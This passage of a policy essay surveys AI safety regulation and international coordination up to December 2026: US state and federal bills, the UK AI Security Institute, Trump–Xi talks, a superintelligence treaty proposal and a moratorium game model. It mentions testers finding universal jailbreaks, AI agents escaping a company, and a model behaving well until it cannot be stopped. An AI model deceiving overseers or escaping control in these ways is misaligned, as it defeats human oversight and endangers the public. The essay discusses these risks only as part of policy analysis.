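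### A short-lived federal order and the state laws

President Biden acted much faster than the Europeans. His executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. President Trump repealed it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

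In 2024, California's legislature tried a stronger measure, SB 1047. The bill would have required safety tests and a way to shut down many models that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024). It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers. After amendments that Anthropic had helped influence, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not they were used for anything risky.

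A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The biggest developers must publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law but endorsed SB 53 because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, in a plan that covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear risks, and loss of control.

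New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before she signed the bill in December. The signed law is close to California's but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents.

| Measure | First proposed | Position in December 2026 | Power to block a model |
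|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Added to the AI Act in 2022–23 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, within the EU |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Repealed in January 2025 | None |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Through a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | None |
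| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | Lost in negotiation |

Illinois has since passed a law of the same kind. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, defends compulsory disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument has some merit. Disclosure gives journalists, rivals and legislators information to work with, and California took only about nine months to get SB 53 from introduction to signature. But a developer can mostly comply with such a law by publishing a plan to take large risks and then following it.

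Even these state laws may not last. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a package that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the dispute went back to Congress.

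### The federal bills of 2026

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The broadest safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced in July. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with stricter rules for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

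In exchange, it would override state laws on AI development for three years. A June draft had contained the same bargain, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers. Whether the bargain is good depends on what replaces the state laws. Outside audits would be better than companies' own accounts of themselves, but companies could lobby one Congress more easily than fifty legislatures.

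Several other bills were under discussion that month, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that none had enough support to pass. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. The Lieu-Moran bill, in addition to its shutdown requirement, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model switched off. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working on another bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it.

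Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating a draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out when the government could block a model under it:

- The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent.
- It would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
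- It would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

"Imminent" is the most troublesome of these words, because a model that behaved well until nobody could stop it would never look like an imminent danger while a court could still act.

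Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. The judge would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or outside evaluators, but would have to consider how an order would harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The evaluators would need no licence, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Banks similarly paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave top ratings to those banks' mortgage bonds.

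One good reason to involve a court is that a president who could halt models without a judge could use that power to punish a company for refusing government demands. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But a law could let officials order a short halt and make them justify it in court within days, which would protect the company almost as well and the public much better. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research.

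Anthropic said after the leak that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise the wording. By then, Congress had little time left to pass any bill. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) had found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September, but progress unlikely to be quick. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

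### President Trump's change of tone

On 14 September 2026, in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation became national news, Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that the industry could regulate itself.

Three weeks later Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations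 as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

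The shift shows that public alarm can move even a hostile president within weeks, faster than democracies are usually thought to act. But he had moved only from denial to a committee, and had not yet agreed to any rule that would bind a company. The choice of an intelligence chief also suggests that he sees the danger mainly as a national security matter. Trahan had argued that safety belonged in the Commerce Department, where the public could see the work. If public criticism is what makes democracies careful, a secretive agency is a poor place for safety work.

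### The National Security Agency's request

The American government can also restrain AI research without any law. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. It wanted them to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses in encryption. The companies had told the government about these weaknesses and did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

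The two companies said in their joint statement of 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The government's request was quick and directly addressed a dangerous capability. It resembled the informal pressure that Chinese officials put on companies, though an American company can refuse publicly. But the government did not publish the request or explain which law, if any, supported it. Because the agency breaks codes itself, outsiders cannot tell whether it wanted to protect the public or keep an advantage. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories would make the same discoveries. A statute could have required the agency to explain its reasons privately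 to a judge or a congressional committee.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its budget is about £66 million a year, many times that of the American federal centre for testing AI. Leading developers give it access to their models, often before release, and its staff look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards.

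In December 2025 the institute reported that its testers had found "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, for every system they had tested. It also reported progress between two models released six months apart. Experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. Few governments know this much about the models they might have to restrain.

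But the institute cannot stop a release. Developers cooperate voluntarily, and if one refused to share a model or ignored a bad result, the institute could only complain. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament still has not passed such a law. If the institute could block releases, companies might show it less, though a law could address that by making access compulsory.

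### Asking a court to stop development

Some campaigners have turned to the courts instead of legislatures. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other American nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the threat to humanity, according to Claims Journal.

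The suit tests Lind's view that existing law is enough, though probably not in a way Lind would welcome. Existing law can prevent harm as well as punish it, because judges can order a business to stop an unfair practice before it does more harm. But the suit faces considerable obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property, and extinction has not yet caused any such loss. A judge would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone, which Dahl thought no expert was entitled to do. An injunction would not restrain Chinese developers. And if company leaders' warnings became the main evidence against them, other executives would have a reason not to voice their fears.

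### What voters want and what companies spend

In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 per cent of registered US voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. A 2025 Gallup poll found that 80 per cent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

Congress passed nothing on frontier AI safety in 2026, and the state laws require paperwork. This is far less than the public tells pollsters it wants, but polls may exaggerate the gap. Respondents have not had to choose between particular bills, and many are thinking of jobs, children or electricity prices. A legislator who addressed those worries but ignored superintelligence would still be responding to voters.

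Companies spend heavily on lobbying governments. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying in 2024 across all its interests. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, estimates that the digital industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels.

The election money was larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic put $20 million into a rival group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. The Democrats' gains in November suggest that the money did not decide the election, but what happened to Bores may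 still deter legislators who are considering strict bills.

### Short electoral horizons

A politician who restricts AI immediately drives away investment and angers donors, but wins no votes for preventing a disaster. This problem would be inherent to democracy, since every democracy has elections.

The American election calendar offers a little support for the charge that short horizons keep democracies from regulating AI. In September, John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, doubted that any AI bill would get a vote before the midterms. But politicians focused on the next election ought to do what voters want now, and most voters wanted rules. Britain's government promised an AI law when it had a large majority and almost five years before it had to face an election, and it still did not pass one.

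Elections did more damage by undoing an existing restraint. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, voters chose Trump, and he repealed it. When citizens can replace their government, they will sometimes lose good policies too. Congress could have made the order much harder to repeal by turning it into a statute.

### Places where a law can fail

An American bill normally has to get through a committee and a full vote in each chamber of Congress, and then past the president. If it had an independent 70 per cent chance at each of those five stages, it would become law only 17 per cent of the time. Under the Senate's own rules, most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

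These obstacles are particular to the American constitution and its customs, and they explain less about AI legislation than they seem to. Britain has very few such obstacles but no AI safety law. The European Union has many, since a law needs the approval of both the Parliament and a large majority of the 27 member governments, yet it has the strictest AI law of any democracy. Congress can also act quickly. The Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, became law about eleven months after senators first introduced it, with two votes against it in the House.

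The difference is that hardly anybody with power opposed it. Extra stages matter most when determined opponents need to win at only one of them, as the opponents of SB 1047 did when they persuaded Newsom to veto the bill. Extra stages can also protect limits on AI. The Senate has passed no AI safety law, but it did stop the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

### Concentrated business interests

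The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups with more at stake in total. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $10 billion and be worth $20 billion to the American public. Each company would lose $2 billion and so have a strong reason to lobby against the rule, while each of 340 million Americans would gain about $59, too little for most of them to write to a senator.

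This explains much of the record, including the veto in California, the softened law in New York and the attempt by France, Germany and Italy to protect their own developers. The United States is unusually exposed because, since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, companies there have been able to spend unlimited amounts on election campaigning as long as they do not coordinate it with candidates. Britain caps what parties and outside groups may spend. Abolishing elections would not remove the problem, because governments without competitive elections also have interests in AI companies. China's state fund was negotiating to invest in DeepSeek, and the Gulf's rulers control their countries' AI companies.

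The companies also disagree about regulation, which gives legislators room to act. Anthropic supported SB 53 while others fought state laws. But Anthropic's October draft bill is a reason not to rely on this disagreement, because a company that wants rules for its industry will still want rules it finds acceptable. Writing a bill is a less visible way to influence the law than blocking one, and the public learned what was in this draft only because somebody leaked it.

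### Fear of falling behind

Speaker Johnson rejected a moratorium because, he said, "we will lose our edge to China." Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. British ministers reportedly delayed their bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and the European Commission cited competitiveness when it proposed postponing its rules. These governments have very different constitutions and election laws, so their shared fear of falling behind is a better explanation than any national difference for why none of them has stopped frontier development. China's leaders share this fear and are just as unwilling to slow down.

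Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. Abiri thinks a country that does so gives up lasting protection for a lead of only a few months, since by one measure the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Clear rules may even help companies, which would then know what they are liable for. Abiri adds that the belief persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like a simple story.

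This argument is persuasive as a case for modest rules. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident within 15 days will not make the United States lose the race to China, and a company that claims otherwise probably has another motive. The argument is less persuasive as a case for a halt, because the narrow gap makes stopping alone more frightening even as it makes racing less rewarding. If China is only months behind, American companies that stopped for a year would probably lose their lead, and a senator who believed that superintelligence would decide the balance of power could reasonably refuse to support a halt.

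Barnett sorts the obstacles to restraint by whether governments could reverse them later. Company influence and states' refusal to accept inspections can be reversed, but more efficient training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. Democracies can therefore recover from much lobbying and delay if both end before such a model exists. Barnett also thinks a country could hardly sustain any slowdown unless it could check that its rivals were slowing down too, and no legislature can arrange that by passing a domestic law.

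## Agreements between democratic and authoritarian states

A dictator who took over the United States and shut down every AI company there might delay superintelligence by only about six months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need roughly that long to catch up if the United States paused alone. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect developers in another country to catch up in a couple of years.

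These are guesses, and Chinese companies might slow down if they had no new American models to copy. But a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco. A country's form of government may therefore matter less than whether it can reach and keep an agreement with rivals that are governed differently.

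### The case for staying ahead of China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that democracies should slow AI development, but only as far as their lead allows. He proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same continuous access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check what the other was doing. Companies would keep training models throughout. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

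*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world." Amodei argues that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects kept control of their AI, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore concludes that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had put it more bluntly on 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

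If advanced AI could make a government permanent, it matters a great deal who gets it first, and a one-party state with a huge surveillance system is a frightening candidate. But a six-month American lead is too short for a slowdown that adds a year or two. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore also asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, but Beijing's hostile reaction shows that they also make China less willing to cooperate on a global slowdown.

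Bauschard considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in one aspect of AI and trail in others. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, puts American private investment at about 23 times China's, while China leads in robotics, patents and energy infrastructure. Turning a better model into a fleet of drones also requires mining minerals, building factories and training crews. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only if it lets one side do something its rival cannot counter, such as disabling the rival's weapons through a cyberattack. An overwhelming American lead could be dangerous too, because Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

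Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing AI will escape human control while assuming it will obey Beijing, which is unfair because Amodei considers both possibilities. But the rest of the criticism is sound. Anyone who accepts some risk of extinction to stay ahead of China should be able to say what China would do with a lead, and how large and lasting the lead would have to be. Anthropic also sells AI models, so it would gain commercially from controls that hold back Chinese competitors. Bauschard still agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

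In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an international deal. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The plan risks part of a short lead for a chance at a much longer slowdown, which is a reasonable gamble if negotiators can tell within a few months whether China is willing to deal.

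### Summits and agreements led by democracies

Democracies have organised most of the international meetings on AI safety, beginning with a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

| Summit | Main result | United States, Britain and China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | All three signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Statement by ministers on severe risks, and a plan to link national safety institutes | China did not sign |
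| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed, the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | All three signed |

Whether a government refused to sign the summit statements did not depend on its regime type. In Paris, the British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and said too little about national security, while the Trump administration objected to international regulation in general. The United States returned to supporting the summit text in New Delhi because the declaration required very little of anyone. None of the four summits limited what companies may build.

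The plan from Seoul became an international network of public bodies that test AI, including the British and American ones. Its members are mostly from democracies, though they include Singapore, where one party has governed since independence. The bodies compare testing methods and run joint exercises. This work is modest, but it is useful because countries will struggle to agree on banning a dangerous ability if they cannot agree on how to measure it.

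In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct with eleven actions for AI developers, such as testing models and reporting their limitations. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish answers to a standard questionnaire about how they follow it. The code is voluntary, and the Chinese government did not take part in writing it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the first binding treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it in September 2024. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it exempts national security and largely exempts research. Each government can also choose how to apply the principles to private companies. The treaty would not stop a company from training a superintelligence, though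 it might help someone whom a welfare algorithm treats unfairly.

A coalition of democracies can agree more easily than the whole world can, and its members already control most of the chip supply. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the worst dangers, such as a biological weapon or an AI system beyond anyone's control, would threaten people under any kind of government. The coalition could still be a good place to work out rules, provided that its members invited China before those rules came to be used against it.

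### The United Nations

Autocracies participate fully in the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI, and a yearly dialogue in which governments discuss how to regulate it. The first dialogue was scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva. The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It is not allowed to recommend particular policies, and its work excludes military AI.

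In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, opposed an effort to establish a shared set of facts, while China supported it. China had its own reasons, since it has more influence in the Assembly than in the G7 and has proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. But a trusted panel could help any later agreement by making it harder for governments to dismiss evidence of danger as a rival's propaganda.

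### The talks between Trump and Xi

An agreement between the United States and China would matter far more than any summit declaration. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The most important result came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). After Trump returned to office, the second round of talks never took place.

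Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, but the two governments described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC that they would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's foreign ministry spokesman said only that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue when China did.

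After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments confirmed that they would create a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that the dialogue would meet by November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. If another swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company, for example, Washington might report it to Beijing or treat it as a private matter for the company.

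The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ even more. Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese record from Xinhua, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a military pledge. In that version, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

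China may have accepted the military pledge without publicising it, but a promise that only one side has published is hard to enforce. Bessent also described the pledge inconsistently, saying first that humans should be involved in "any" military decision and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

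Trump's statement opposing robust regulation came on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, three days after his administration tightened its chip controls. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The two governments agreed on a crisis channel about four months after promising to hold talks, which is quick for rivals. But they have announced no limits on the AI that either country may develop. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify an agreement. This work could begin before either president accepts a limit, and having an inspection method ready would remove one excuse for refusing a limit later.

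### Why some treaties held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful agreement to restrict a technology. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, including democracies such as Denmark and authoritarian states such as North Korea. Companies could make substitutes, so people did not have to give up refrigerators. Members agreed not to trade the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid the extra costs that poor members faced. China joined in 1991, after the other members had agreed to set up a fund for these payments.

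The Montreal Protocol has also survived cheating in an autocracy. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Outsiders could detect the emissions by sampling the air, so they did not have to rely on Chinese officials to report them honestly.

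The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids all other members from having them. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. The American and Soviet governments both backed the treaty because neither wanted more nuclear rivals. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

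The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors, but they have missed important violations. Iraq worked on a bomb in secret while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed the programme, many governments accepted broader inspections. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then tested a bomb. Three other nuclear states, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined.

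The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, which made the Soviet Union's enormous breach easier to hide. Negotiators later spent years designing an inspection system, and in 2001 the United States rejected their draft. The Bush administration argued that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets. American officials are likely to raise the same objections to foreign inspectors in their AI data centres.

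These treaties worked best when outsiders could detect cheating and members gained more by staying in than by leaving. Regime type did not determine which ones held. In ease of detection, AI is closer to nuclear technology than to germ weapons, because training a frontier model takes a large building that uses a lot of electricity, while a germ weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Making membership worthwhile is harder. Refrigerator makers had a substitute for CFCs, but nobody can offer a government a safe replacement for superintelligence. A treaty can offer at most continued use of existing AI and confidence that rivals have stopped too.

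### Do democracies keep treaties better?

Scholars have found some evidence that democracies are more reliable partners than other states. Brett Ashley Leeds found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that democracies were less likely to violate their alliance commitments when war broke out. One common explanation is that voters and legislators can punish a leader who breaks a public promise. Journalists and opposition politicians also make it harder to cheat in secret.

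However, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that changing majorities make it difficult for democracies to keep long-term commitments. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons examined whether governments kept a promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments. Countries with a strong rule of law were more likely to comply, but competitive elections gave no similar advantage. Similarly, checks on governments seemed to encourage honesty about COVID-19 deaths more than elections did.

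The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is evidence against the view that democracies reliably keep their agreements. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits, but President Trump pulled the United States out in 2018. The Senate had not ratified the deal as a treaty, so a new president could leave it easily. An AI treaty ratified by the Senate would have broader political support, because ratification takes two-thirds of the senators voting. A later president could still withdraw, as George W. Bush did from a ratified treaty on missile defences in 2002.

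An AI treaty between the United States and China would face different risks from each side. The United States would find it hard to hide a large project for long, but might openly abandon the treaty after an election. China's leadership changes less often, so its policy might be steadier, but outsiders would have more reason to worry about hidden data centres. Inspections address hidden data centres better than they address withdrawal, so the treaty would also need a long notice period before a country could leave.

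### A treaty against premature superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, have drafted a treaty to postpone it until developers can build it safely. They think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition and be the first members of its executive council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

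The treaty would regulate training runs according to how much computing they used. It would ban any run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. This limit is strict, since by the proposal's figures DeepSeek used about four times as much computing to train its R1 model. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but could do smaller ones freely. People could continue to use existing AI.

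To enforce those limits, the treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and almost four years to reach 10^24. So someone could evade the approval rule with a small hidden cluster, but would need many such clusters working together to break the ban within a few months.

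More efficient methods could make a model dangerous without a larger training run, so the treaty would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers as well as physical evidence. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and surprise inspections. Officials would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access to large data centres, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

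Countries that refused to join could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt their superintelligence projects if necessary. These measures might work against a small state that depends on imported chips. Using them against a nuclear power would be much more dangerous, and only China could put serious pressure on the United States, and vice versa. The treaty would hold only as long as both preferred it to a race. It would also give two governments, one of them authoritarian, great power over everyone else's technology. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries some authoritarian risk but consider the present race riskier.

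In 2025 they thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they also thought the political will to adopt it did not exist. Progress in training methods has since weakened the proposed limits. Even at Barnett's slowest estimate of that progress, a training run of 10^24 operations can now achieve what took about three times as many operations a year ago. The coalition could lower the limits, but it would then have to inspect more facilities.

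### When a moratorium serves both states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to test the common assumption that a moratorium is irrational for each country even if it would be better for all. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both countries. Pausing makes a state slower, but its own AI carries no such risk.

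In the model, winning safely is worth 1. How much a state loses from a rival's safe victory depends on the winner's advantage, and in the harshest version the loser gets nothing. If control is lost, both states lose an amount C, whoever caused it. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and C is 5, so losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good. If uncertainty about the technology is set fairly low, a state that races against a paused rival wins about 82 per cent of the time.

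The table gives one state's expected payoff, calculated from the model's formulas. The rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| This state races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, for an expected value of 0.50. If this state races alone, it wins 82 per cent of the time, but the risk of catastrophe reduces the average value of a victory to 0.10 (0.85 minus 15 per cent of 5). Its expected value falls to 0.08, so it has no reason to break a moratorium that its rival is keeping. But if the rival is racing, this state does slightly better by racing too. Both a joint pause and a joint race are therefore stable, and which one happens depends on trust.

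In the model, a moratorium between two equal states is stable only if C exceeds about 1.6. Below that, each would break the agreement even if the other kept it. Above about 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did, so they would hardly need a treaty. Between these values, verification can determine the outcome. A state does better by pausing if it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is above 20 per cent when C is 5, or above about 79 per cent when C is 2. Inspections are therefore most valuable when governments are moderately worried about losing control.

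The model also partly supports Amodei. A state so far ahead that it would win an equal contest 95 per cent of the time does best to pause even if its rival races. But the rival would keep racing unless C exceeded about 3.9, because it would have little chance of winning if it paused. The actual American lead is probably too small to give that much security.

The model assumes that if both states pause, one of them will still eventually build a superintelligence without risk. This makes a pause more attractive than a ban lasting decades would be. The model also assumes only two states, a single decision and no disagreements within governments. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The model shows that self-interest need not always lead China and the United States to race, but it does not predict that they will stop.

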